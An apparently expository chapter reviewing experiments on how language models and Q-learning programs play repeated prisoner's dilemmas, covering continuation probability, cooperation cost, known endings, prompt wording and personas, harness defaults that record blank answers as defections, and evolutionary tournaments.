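People seem to find cooperation very hard when it is only just an equilibrium. When Vespa and colleagues changed δ to such a value in one experiment, free-form messages no longer led to successful cooperation, though they had produced high cooperation at the original δ. In Kasberger and colleagues' game with an R of 40, people cooperated in 21% of moves at a δ of 0.5, even though the threshold of 0.4 made conditions more favourable. By contrast, four of Pal and colleagues' five models opened with cooperation at least 49 times out of 50.

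Whether this is costly depends on what the model does next. At a δ of 0.5, two players who always cooperate can each expect 6 points over a whole game. The replies that Pal and colleagues recorded imply the following totals for an opponent that always defects:

- against Llama, 6 points;
- against GPT-5, about 6.9;
- against Claude, about 7.3.

Llama lost nothing by ignoring δ, because grim trigger is an equilibrium at every δ in the experiment. Claude's insensitivity to δ could hurt its score, since it would expect 0.67 points against a constant defector, while defecting throughout would have earned it 2. GPT-5 adjusted in the right direction, but too little to make constant defection unprofitable. Pal and colleagues find that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini, the two models that adapted most sensibly, had an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values of δ.

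A model can therefore respond to δ without playing an equilibrium, or the reverse. An experiment with δ at 0.3 would be a more severe test of whether a model responds to δ, because cooperation could then no longer be an equilibrium.

### A range wholly above the threshold

Tewolde and colleagues varied δ over 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in their repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation was insensitive to it. Their models did respond to repetition itself, averaging 1.77 points per round with δ at 0.8, compared with 1.10 in the one-shot game. Mutual defection pays 1 point per round and mutual cooperation pays 2.

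All three values of δ are above both the grim-trigger threshold (0.5) and the point where risk dominance begins (0.67). The critical belief, which is the lowest probability of conditional cooperation by its partner at which a player should cooperate, is 43% at a δ of 0.7, 25% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.9. A model that thought its partner at least as likely as not to cooperate conditionally should have cooperated at all three values, so a fully rational population could have produced the same flat result.

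Still, Tewolde and colleagues' range of δ was wide enough to show a response like people's. In Kasberger and colleagues' game with an R of 40, people cooperated much more when δ rose from 0.75 to 0.9, which lowered the critical belief from 27% to 9%. The critical belief changed more than that across Tewolde and colleagues' range, but the models showed no comparable response. One explanation is that people differ in how much they trust a stranger, so each increase in δ persuades a few more of them to cooperate. Copies of one model may all have roughly the same expectations and would then all switch at about the same δ, which could lie outside the range tested.

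Tewolde and colleagues describe their finding as a replication of Pal and colleagues'. This is fair for Claude and Llama but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cooperative openings fell from 45 to 30 when δ dropped from 0.9 to 0.8. Tewolde and colleagues tested a different Gemini model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### Algorithms that learn by playing

Kasberger and colleagues mainly wanted to compare people with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program starts with no information about the game. It estimates the long-run value of each move after each recent history of play, and updates the estimate after each payoff. As it trains, it tries random moves less and less often. In these experiments, two of these programs trained against each other until neither had changed its strategy for a billion rounds.

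The programs generally cooperated more as δ and R rose, as people do. They never cooperated when δ was 0.5 and R was 32 or 40, and in the standard set-up they averaged no more than 60% cooperation in any game. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the study, reports that people cooperated more than the standard programs in all twelve combinations of δ and R, and significantly more in eight. Programs that explored more during training cooperated more than people when both δ and R were very high.

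The 2024 version also includes GPT-3.5, as it was in March 2023. The model cooperated about 75% to 80% of the time, and neither δ nor R made a noticeable difference, although the researchers had tried to make both stand out in the prompt. It cooperated significantly more than people when δ and R were low, but its rate was statistically indistinguishable from theirs when both were high. An experimenter who tested only games that favour cooperation might therefore have concluded that GPT-3.5 played like a person.

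Of the three experiments, only this one includes a repeated game below the grim-trigger threshold. When δ is 0.5 and R is 32, a player does better to defect even if it is certain that its partner follows grim trigger. People cooperated in 8% of moves in this game, and GPT-3.5 cooperated roughly ten times as often.

Kasberger and colleagues concluded that language models could not maximise long-run payoffs under strategic uncertainty. The evidence supports this for GPT-3.5, but the conclusion is too broad for later models, given how Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 responded to δ. The contrast with Q-learning is still useful. A Q-learning program learns its strategy from the payoffs it receives over many plays of one game, whereas a language model has to work out from a description what δ and the payoffs imply, or rely on what it learned about such games in training.

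### Raising the cost of cooperation

To vary the cost, Pal and colleagues used their games with payoffs of 10 + *x*, 10, *x* and 0, where *x* is the cost of cooperating. They tested every whole number from 0 to 10. The grim-trigger threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is then simply

δ ≥ *x*/10.

The game is not a prisoner's dilemma at the two extreme values of *x*. When *x* is 0, a player loses no points by cooperating. When *x* is 10, the two players' points add up to 20 whatever they do, so cooperation only moves points from one player to the other.

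Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation in at least 48 of 50 answers at every *x*. The table shows the replies that did change, again as the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

| *x* | Threshold | Gemini, opening | Gemini, after DD | GPT-4o, after DD | GPT-5, after DD | Llama, after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 46 | 36 | 47 | 49 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 50 | 12 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
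| 5 | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 43 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 19 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Four models became less willing to restart cooperation after mutual defection as the cost rose, the direction theory predicts. Claude always restarted it until *x* reached 10, and then never did. After its partner had exploited it, Llama gave 43 cooperative answers when *x* was 1, 5 when it was 5 and 47 when it was 10. At a temperature of zero, such large changes may only mean that the model was close to undecided.

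The prompts in these runs said "several rounds" and gave no δ, so each model had to assume one. If "several" means five rounds on average, δ is 0.8. Grim trigger can then sustain cooperation up to an *x* of 8, but a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect should stop cooperating once *x* is above about 6.7. Gemini's opening moves roughly fit these thresholds. It cooperated in 31 answers when *x* was 6, 24 when it was 8 and 5 when it was 9.

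GPT-5 opened with cooperation 48 times when *x* was 9, which makes sense only for a player that expects at least ten rounds on average and has some confidence in its partner. When *x* was 10 it cooperated only 8 times, so it responded to the fact that cooperation no longer produced anything. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama did not, and still opened with cooperation in all 50 answers.

Most of these adjustments would never appear in a match between two of the models. In self-play, every model except Gemini would cooperate close to 100% of the time for any *x* from 1 to 9, even though GPT-4o's response to mutual defection changed almost completely between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3. Among people, by contrast, a higher cost of cooperating lowers the cooperation rate.

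### When models know which round is last

Pal and colleagues' five models all cooperated throughout matches of "at least 10 rounds". The researchers also ran a version whose prompt said the interaction would last 10 rounds. In each version, every model played one match against each of the other models and one against a copy of itself.

When the models knew the length of the game, only GPT-5 changed its behavior. In every match, it cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. This resembles Nash's prediction that Dresher and Flood's subjects would cooperate until a little aggression at the end.

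A player doesn't need to predict its partner's move in round 10, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In round 9, however, defecting can lose the player its partner's cooperation in round 10. Suppose the partner will certainly cooperate in round 9, and will defect in round 10 if the player defects in round 9. Let *r* be the probability that the partner cooperates in round 10 if the player cooperates in round 9.

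- Defecting in both rounds earns T + P.
- Cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 earns R + *r*T + (1 − *r*)P on average.

Waiting is better if

*r* > (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 0.5 with these payoffs. A player should start defecting in round 9 only if it thinks its partner more likely than not to defect in round 10 anyway. Each earlier round requires a further belief about what the partner expects.

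GPT-5's timing therefore suited its matches with the other four models, all of which were still cooperating at the end. It scored 32 points in each match and its partner scored 27. When it played a copy of itself, both defected in round 10 and scored 28. Either copy could have scored 30 by also defecting in round 9, but neither took this second step of backward induction.

Affonso's data, from newer models, show the same contrast on a larger scale. The next table gives cooperation rates for all the ten-round cooperation games, not only the prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts stated the number of rounds.

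| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating abruptly, falling to zero after cooperating more than 54% of the time in round 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.3% and 58.9% of the time in the last round, close to Opus 4.6's rate.

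The figure for Opus 4.6 may partly reflect its partners, which were fixed programs, some of which defected constantly or at random. A model that retaliates will cooperate less with such partners after round 1, whether or not it knows when the game ends. If Opus 4.6 had replied to cooperation and defection in round 10 at its overall rates, and its partners had cooperated as often as they did over the whole game, it would have cooperated about 68% of the time. By this rough estimate, the approaching end accounts for about 11 percentage points of the fall, and the partners that defected constantly or at random account for most of the rest. Opus 4.6 probably still cooperated in the last round with most partners that were still cooperating.

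### Reasons for cooperating in the last round

Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models value cooperation for its own sake. The evidence is that they still mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning in the final round, whereas Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation until round 9 and then about strategy and defection. Affonso adds that the experiment cannot rule out that the Claude models instead fail to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

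Pal and colleagues' one-shot results count against a general preference for cooperating, at least for an earlier Claude model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each defected in all 50 one-shot answers but cooperated in round 10 of every ten-round match. Both situations have the same payoffs and no later rounds, so a model that valued cooperation in itself should have cooperated in both. A preference for repaying a partner who has cooperated nine times would fit these results better. Of the five models, only Llama cooperated in both situations, which matches a general preference for cooperating.

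Failure to reason backward is at most part of the explanation, because round 10 doesn't require backward reasoning. A model only has to notice that the round is the last and then compare two pairs of payoffs. The one-shot answers suggest that Claude and GPT-4o could make the comparison, so they may not have noticed that round 10 was the last. The one-shot prompt stated that there would be no further interaction, while the repeated-game prompt gave the number of rounds near the top and the current round at the bottom, after a list of earlier moves. The repeated-game prompt also told the models to answer with one letter and no explanation. GPT-5, the only model that defected, ran with high reasoning effort.

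That explanation works less well for Affonso's Claude models, which wrote out their reasoning before they moved. Models may also be imitating people, who often cooperate for most of a game with a known ending. But people's cooperation declines gradually to between 10% and 20%, while Pal and colleagues' models either cooperated to the end or defected only once, and Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from more than half to zero in a single round. If the models are imitating anything, it may be people's writing about cooperation, which often recommends it, rather than how people play.

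Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to Kreps and colleagues' theory, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it near the end. The moves fit the theory, but they are also the best reply to a partner that plays tit-for-tat, so a theory of reputation is not needed to explain them.

An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by adding the one-shot prompt's sentence about no further interaction to the prompt for round 10 of a ten-round match. If Claude Sonnet 4 then defected, it had probably overlooked the ending when the prompt lacked that sentence. If it still cooperated, the nine earlier rounds of cooperation must have mattered to its choice.

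## What can distort the measurement

Claude Sonnet 4 may have cooperated in the last round only because its prompt did not explicitly state that no more rounds would follow. Other details of an experiment can distort its results much more. In one case, most of the moves that researchers recorded for a model were not choices.

### Moves that the model never made

The harness needs a move from each player in every round, so its programmer has to decide what happens when a model's answer is blank or unreadable. One option is to record a default move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, explain how such a default spoiled much of their earlier paper.

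In one study, seven models played 400 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with several other games. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, every match lasted 15 rounds, and the players exchanged messages before each move. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often used up the limit before reaching an answer, and the harness recorded the empty text as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 moves, or 78%. GPT-5-mini gave 19 empty answers, and the other five models gave none.

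The table gives cooperation rates for all seven models together, over all pairings.

| Rounds | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in non-empty answers | Share of answers that were empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 5.1% |
| 3–4 | 85.9% | 95.4% | 9.9% |
| 5–6 | 82.0% | 93.8% | 12.6% |
| 7–8 | 79.5% | 93.0% | 14.5% |
| 9–10 | 76.1% | 89.4% | 14.9% |
| 11–15 | 76.0% | 89.5% | 15.1% |

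When the models answered, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%. The recorded rate fell much further because more and more answers were empty. The counts imply that Kimi failed to answer at most a third of the time in rounds 1 and 2 but more than 90% of the time in the last five rounds, possibly because the history grows with every round and gives a model more to reason about. The empty answers made Kimi look increasingly hostile, like a player who had planned to exploit its partner late in the match. Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally described this as "strategic defection timing" but have since withdrawn the claim.

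The default also distorts the results of models that do answer. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat and B's strategy is to cooperate in every round, but B's answers are empty from round 3 onwards.

| Round | A's move | B's answer | Move recorded for B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Empty | Defect | 0, 5 |
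| 4 | Defect | Empty | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Defect | Empty | Defect | 1, 1 |

Without the failures, each player would have scored 15 points. Instead, B wins 13 to 8, and A's cooperation rate falls from 100% to 60%.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun call this the "zombie-opponent effect". They used a chess-style rating system based on which model scored more in each match. Removing the invalid data raised the other six models' ratings for the prisoner's dilemma by 116 to 144 points. In a bluffing game, the default move was the lowest possible claim. Kimi lost most of those matches, so the error inflated the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to play perfectly.

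Deleting the empty answers corrects only part of the error. In the example, it would raise B's cooperation rate to 100% but leave A's two defections, which were reactions to moves B never made. The corrected rates in the first table have the same problem because they include other models' replies to Kimi's recorded defections, so the true rates may have been even higher. The remaining answers are also not a random sample, because a model may be more likely to finish its reasoning when the decision is easy. A safer remedy is to raise the token limit and replay every match that contains a failed answer.

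Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, also record a defection by default when their harness cannot read an answer after asking twice. They call this conservative, which is true for a claim that models cooperate but not for a claim that a certain prompt makes them defect, because a prompt that produced more unreadable answers would seem to produce more defection. Their harness saves every raw answer and marks the invalid ones, so a researcher can check for this.

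Pal and colleagues report how many of 50 answers were the cooperative letter. This count alone doesn't show whether the remaining answers were defections or blanks. However, GPT-5, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 50 out of 50 in many situations, so it must have answered every time in those. Akata and colleagues asked for single-token answers, which don't suit reasoning models because they leave no room for reasoning before the move. Even a single token may not be one of the two letters.

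### A prediction for a different game

The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper also compared the models with the wrong theoretical prediction. The program ended every match after 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round, but the paper described matches of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, in which both players knew the upper limit. Backward induction can start from a known limit, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun took constant defection as the rational benchmark and cooperation as a departure from it. The corrected paper drops the benchmark and reports the high cooperation only as an observation.

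The right prediction depends on what the players believe about the ending. Those beliefs come from the prompt, whatever the program does.

If the prompt doesn't say when a match will end, the model has to guess. Suppose it thinks the match will last either 10 or 20 rounds, with equal probability. In round 10, it expects a 50% chance of another round. Once round 11 begins, it is certain that the match will last 20 rounds, so it has good reason to cooperate in round 15. A model that had guessed 15 rounds would defect in that round. Both choices would be rational, so researchers cannot tell from a move in round 15 whether a model has failed to think about the end.

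Pal and colleagues used the phrase "several rounds", which rules out a one-shot game but does not specify how many rounds remain. For matches that stopped after the tenth round, they used "at least 10 rounds", which guarantees that another round will follow each of the first nine. A partner will therefore have time to retaliate against an early defection, so the models' full cooperation in those matches is weak evidence about how they play when another round is not guaranteed.

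An experimenter can also state a continuation probability that the program does not follow. Tewolde and colleagues told models that there was an 80% chance of another round, but ran every match for 15 rounds to avoid large random differences in length. With real random draws, only about 4% of matches would have lasted that long. To compensate, they weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching that round. They estimate that leaving out later rounds changes a score by at most 4.2% of the payoff range.

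This substitution seems harmless for a language model that sees one match at a time, because a match of 15 rounds is unusual but possible. It would not work for a Q-learning program, which plays the same game many times and could learn that round 15 is always the last.

Scores should weight earlier rounds more heavily than later ones to match the game that the prompt describes, but Tewolde and colleagues warn that some recent studies leave these weights out. A plain average makes defection look less rewarding than it is in that game. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player that always defects against a grim-trigger player gets 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round. Over 15 rounds, its plain average is 1.13 points and its weighted average is 1.41, while mutual cooperation averages 2 either way.

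### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues repeated their test of single replies nine times, adding a different sentence to the prompt each time. Four of the sentences were competitive, four were cooperative, and one was "Play like a pro." The table shows how many of 50 answers were cooperative. It gives the opening move for the competitive sentences and the reply after CD (the model cooperated and the partner defected) for the cooperative ones, because these replies varied most between models.

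| Added sentence | Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Opening | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Opening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Opening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Opening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
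| "Think about winning." | Opening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| None | After CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | After CD | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | After CD | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | After CD | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "Be a saint." | After CD | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The most surprising result came from adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt. This added almost nothing to the rules, since the prompt already explained that a player's final reward was its total points over all rounds. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o stopped opening with cooperation altogether. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, though Llama switched to grim trigger.

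An agent told to get as many points as possible can still have good reason to cooperate. If the game is likely enough to continue, two grim-trigger players each do best by cooperating. Telling an agent to "try to get more points than the other agent" gives it a different goal. Two players who always cooperate finish level, so mutual cooperation can never achieve that goal, and constant defection is a sensible response. An experimenter who treated both instructions simply as competitive framing would mistake a new goal for a reminder of the old one.

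With any of the four cooperative sentences, every model always opened with cooperation and restarted it after mutual defection. But when told to be fair or saintly, the models differed in how they treated a partner that had exploited them. With "Be a saint", four models cooperated unconditionally, while Llama always retaliated against exploitation. Llama had sometimes forgiven exploitation with no added sentence, so the instruction made it less forgiving.

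The instruction "Play like a pro" hardly changed how Gemini or GPT-4o played. Claude, which had always returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner, now did so in only 5 of 50 answers. Llama again switched to grim trigger.

### Why the same goal led to different results

Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximise its own total points. The models still cooperated well in the repeated game, averaging 1.77 of a possible 2 points per round. In their written reasoning, they often justified cooperation as being in their own interest. The two experiments differ in many ways that could explain the contrast.

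| | Pal and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Future rounds | "Several rounds" | 80% chance of another round |
| Effect of a move on later play | Not mentioned | The other player will see the move and may react to it |
| Position of the goal | Near the end, after the payoffs | At the start |
| Form of the answer | One letter, no explanation | Percentages, after written reasoning for all but one model |
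| History | One invented round, or none | Up to three rounds of a real match |
| T, R, P, S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Temperature | 0 for all models but GPT-5 | 1 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B |

The payoffs are an unlikely explanation. To cooperate at a δ of 0.8, a player needs 25% confidence in its partner in Tewolde and colleagues' game, but only 14% with Pal and colleagues' payoffs. Newer models cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4o took part in both experiments. It never opened with cooperation after Pal and colleagues' sentence, but it averaged 1.75 points per round in Tewolde and colleagues' game, where a constant defector would average only about 1.4 against partners that retaliate.

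Cooperation does not seem to require written reasoning, since Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77 points both with and without it. Reasoning also does not always prevent defection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, still defected after Pal and colleagues' sentence.

A more likely cause is the difference in what the models were told about the future. Tewolde and colleagues told each model that the other player would see its moves and that this might influence later decisions, which is the main reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Pal and colleagues left their models to infer this. Adding only that remark to Pal and colleagues' prompt would test this explanation.

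### Personas and page layout

Experimenters often give a model a persona, a short description of the character it should play. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Phelps and Russell's *The machine psychology of cooperation* (2025) tested 15 personas on GPT-3.5, three in each of five groups. One was a ruthless equities trader and another a community organiser. Phelps and Russell presented the game as a story about investment banking. They combined each persona with 30 random variations in other details, such as the labels for the moves and the partner's pronouns, which gave 450 simulated participants. Each played against four fixed strategies.

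Cooperation was highest with the altruistic personas, followed by the cooperative, control, selfish and competitive ones. The random variations make it unlikely that this order came from a particular choice of labels. But the result mainly shows that GPT-3.5 could follow an assigned persona. A run in which the prompt describes the player as ruthless is little evidence of how a model behaves by default.

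Even the layout of a persona can affect the results. Ye and colleagues wrote one persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and judged the content to be the same in all three. Each game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they ran every condition 30 times.

When GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the entire difference between T and R, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. Its score with the bullet points implies that it defected in about a quarter of rounds.

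When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet-point persona than with the prose persona. The gap was much smaller when GPT-5.2 played a program that always cooperates. One possible reason is that a copy, unlike the program, can retaliate, so a few early defections may lead to many more.

The size of the effect in self-play varied greatly between models:

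| Model | Difference in cooperation between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 percentage points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 percentage points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 percentage point |

A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek V3.2 would have concluded that layout does not matter.

Ye and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the prose persona. A moralised version, which described the moves as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", produced more cooperation than the standard version. Another version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding. This misdescribes the game. Defection is the safer move, because a defector always gets at least 1 point, while a cooperator can get 0.

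The format of the history mattered much less. Ye and colleagues showed earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Most of these changes moved the cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points and the average payoff by less than 0.2 points.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a similar difference between models in their bluffing game. When they replaced the game's story with a formal or minimal description, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. Their first version had wrongly reported that both models stopped bluffing completely, because the analysis code read the results from a field that was missing from the reworded runs and recorded the missing data as zero.

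A model should react to a change in δ or in the payoffs, but not to a change from prose to bullet points. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend that, before running an experiment, researchers state their claim and decide which changes should not affect it. If the claim fails when only the layout changes, they would call it "implementation-sensitive" rather than a finding about cooperation.

### Models that know the game

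A language model has probably read thousands of pages on the prisoner's dilemma, including advice on how to play it. Tewolde and colleagues left out the game's name and called the moves A0 and A1 to keep models from recognising it. Gemini 3 Flash still did so in one example from the one-shot game, where it listed the four payoffs and immediately wrote, "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma."

Neutral labels can rule out the explanation that a model cooperates because "cooperate" sounds better than "defect". They cannot hide the order of the payoffs, which defines the game. Unusual payoffs, such as Anwar and Georgalos's 37, 30, 17 and 0, make a model less likely to repeat an answer from its training data for that exact table, but it can still recognise the game by comparing the numbers.

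A stronger check is to change the payoffs so that the best move changes too, as in the game harmony, where a player should cooperate even in a single round. A model that recites a standard answer about the prisoner's dilemma instead of reading the payoff table will get this game wrong. Pal and colleagues' games included a similar check, in which the cost of cooperating equalled its benefit. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, which suggests that they did not calculate their opening moves from the payoffs.

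A model's recognition of the game is a problem when researchers use the result to predict what the model will do in situations it has not read about. It does not make the model's play invalid, since an economist would recognise the game too.

Familiarity does not fully explain how well models cooperate, either. The figures below, from Tewolde and colleagues, show the average share of the possible gain over mutual defection that models achieved in four repeated games.

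| Repeated game | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Trust game | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 77% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 36% |
| Public goods game | 33% |

In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns. Tewolde and colleagues believe they were the first to test AI agents on this version, yet the models achieved more of the gain in it than in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the trust game because the players' combined payoff depends only on whether the first one invests. The public goods game is also well known, but the models did worst in it. It has three players, which makes it harder to punish one defector without also hurting a cooperator.

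### Whether play in the game predicts anything else

Companies that deploy software agents care more about how an agent will treat suppliers, customers and other agents than about its score in a game. There is little evidence that the game predicts such behaviour. Affonso found that models' cooperation was unrelated to how much they demanded in bargaining games, so a model that cooperates reliably may still demand a lot when bargaining.

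Results do not always carry over even from one social dilemma to another. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and traveller's dilemma.

At one point, Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data seemed to show that models with high ratings in the prisoner's dilemma had low ratings in the bluffing game, with a correlation of −0.82. Much of this came from the defaults, which made Kimi look like a ruthless defector in the first game and a very poor bluffer in the second. When they kept only models with enough valid answers in both games, five remained and the correlation was +0.04. They conclude that this is too few models to settle whether ratings in the two games are related. With four models, two unrelated rankings would be identical or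 exactly reversed one time in 12.

None of these studies tested whether the models that cooperated in the game also cooperated in a realistic job. The delivery story suggests that their behavior might differ because an agent that compiles road reports isn't shown a payoff table. It has to notice that copying yesterday's report would harm the other firm, and it may not find out for days that the other firm has been sending stale reports. It also has instructions from its own firm, which may not mention the other firm at all.

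A direct test would give the same models both the game and the delivery job, with equivalent incentives, and compare how the models rank in each. It would need far more than five models.

### A checklist for experimenters

- Give reasoning models enough tokens to finish their answers.
- Save every raw answer, and report blank and unreadable ones by model and by round. Replay the matches that contain them.
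- State the ending rule in the prompt, and base the theoretical prediction on what the prompt says.
- If matches have a fixed length but the prompt gives a δ, weight each round's payoff by the chance of reaching it.
- Publish the complete prompt, and include a run with no goal or persona.
- Vary the wording and layout, and do so for several models.
- Add a game with different payoffs in which the best move is different.
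- Test the models on the task of interest before drawing conclusions about it.

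## Tournaments, evolving populations and changing partners

A strategy's score depends on its opponent. The table below shows how three strategies score against each other with the delivery payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ at 0.8. Each cell gives the expected total for the strategy on the left.

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
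| Always cooperate | 15 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 15 | 4 | 11.3 |
| Always defect | 25 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

If each strategy plays all three, always defect comes first because it scores 25 points against always cooperate. Without always cooperate in the tournament, tit-for-tat would average 9.5 points and always defect only 7.

### Replicator dynamics, step by step

A tournament takes the mix of players as given. If people can choose which agent to use, they will tend to pick ones that have done well, and the mix will change. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process. At each step, a strategy's share of the population changes according to

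new share = old share × (strategy's average score / population's average score).

Suppose each of the three strategies starts with a third of the population. Always defect scores 13 and the average is 11.4, so always defect's share grows to 33.3% × 13/11.4, or about 38%. Tit-for-tat stays at 33% and always cooperate falls to 29%. In the second step there are fewer unconditional cooperators to exploit, so always defect's score drops to 12.1. That is still above tit-for-tat's 10.8 and the average of 10.9, so always defect grows again, to 42%.

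| Steps taken | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29% | 33% | 38% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 42% | 10.3 |
| 7 | 9% | 38% | 53% | 8.5 |
| 20 | 4% | 93% | 3% | 14.5 |

After seven steps, always defect appears to be winning, but it has already driven out most of the players it was exploiting. Tit-for-tat players still earn 15 points from each other, while constant defectors earn 5 from each other, so tit-for-tat takes over.

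In a population of only tit-for-tat and always defect, tit-for-tat spreads if its share starts above 1/7 and shrinks if it starts below. This threshold equals the critical belief for these payoffs, because a player's chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner is tit-for-tat's share of the population.

In a one-shot game, tit-for-tat has no chance to retaliate, so it behaves exactly like always cooperate. If a share *c* of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 3*c* points and a defector 1 + 4*c*, which is always more. If half the population cooperates at first, that share falls to 33% and then to 18%. The average score falls from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50, and approaches 1. The process that favors cooperation in the repeated game therefore eliminates it here, and everyone ends up worse off, including the defectors.

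### Language models among classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into evolving populations of this kind. The models made 31,949 decisions in seven tournaments. The first six tournaments each started with 24 players: two copies of a Google model, two of an OpenAI model and two of each of ten classic strategies. Every player played every other player in each of five phases. After each phase, the researchers multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score and rounded to whole players.

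The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included an instruction to maximise total score and gave a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round. These probabilities correspond to δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The last is well below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, so no strategy could make steady cooperation worthwhile.

The older models in the table are Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Cooperation rates cover all opponents and phases.

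| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation | GPT's cooperation | Gemini copies at the end | GPT copies at the end | Most common strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, δ = 0.9 | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift (6) |
| Older models, δ = 0.75 | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer models, δ = 0.9 | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, δ = 0.75 | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 | All equal |
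| Newer models, δ = 0.25 | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, δ = 0.9, with a random player put back in each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |

The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. It did better than either model in both tournaments that the newer models played at a δ of 0.9. By average score, the models placed between fourth and ninth out of twelve, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call them highly competitive. The models survived in the population more often than they increased their share of it.

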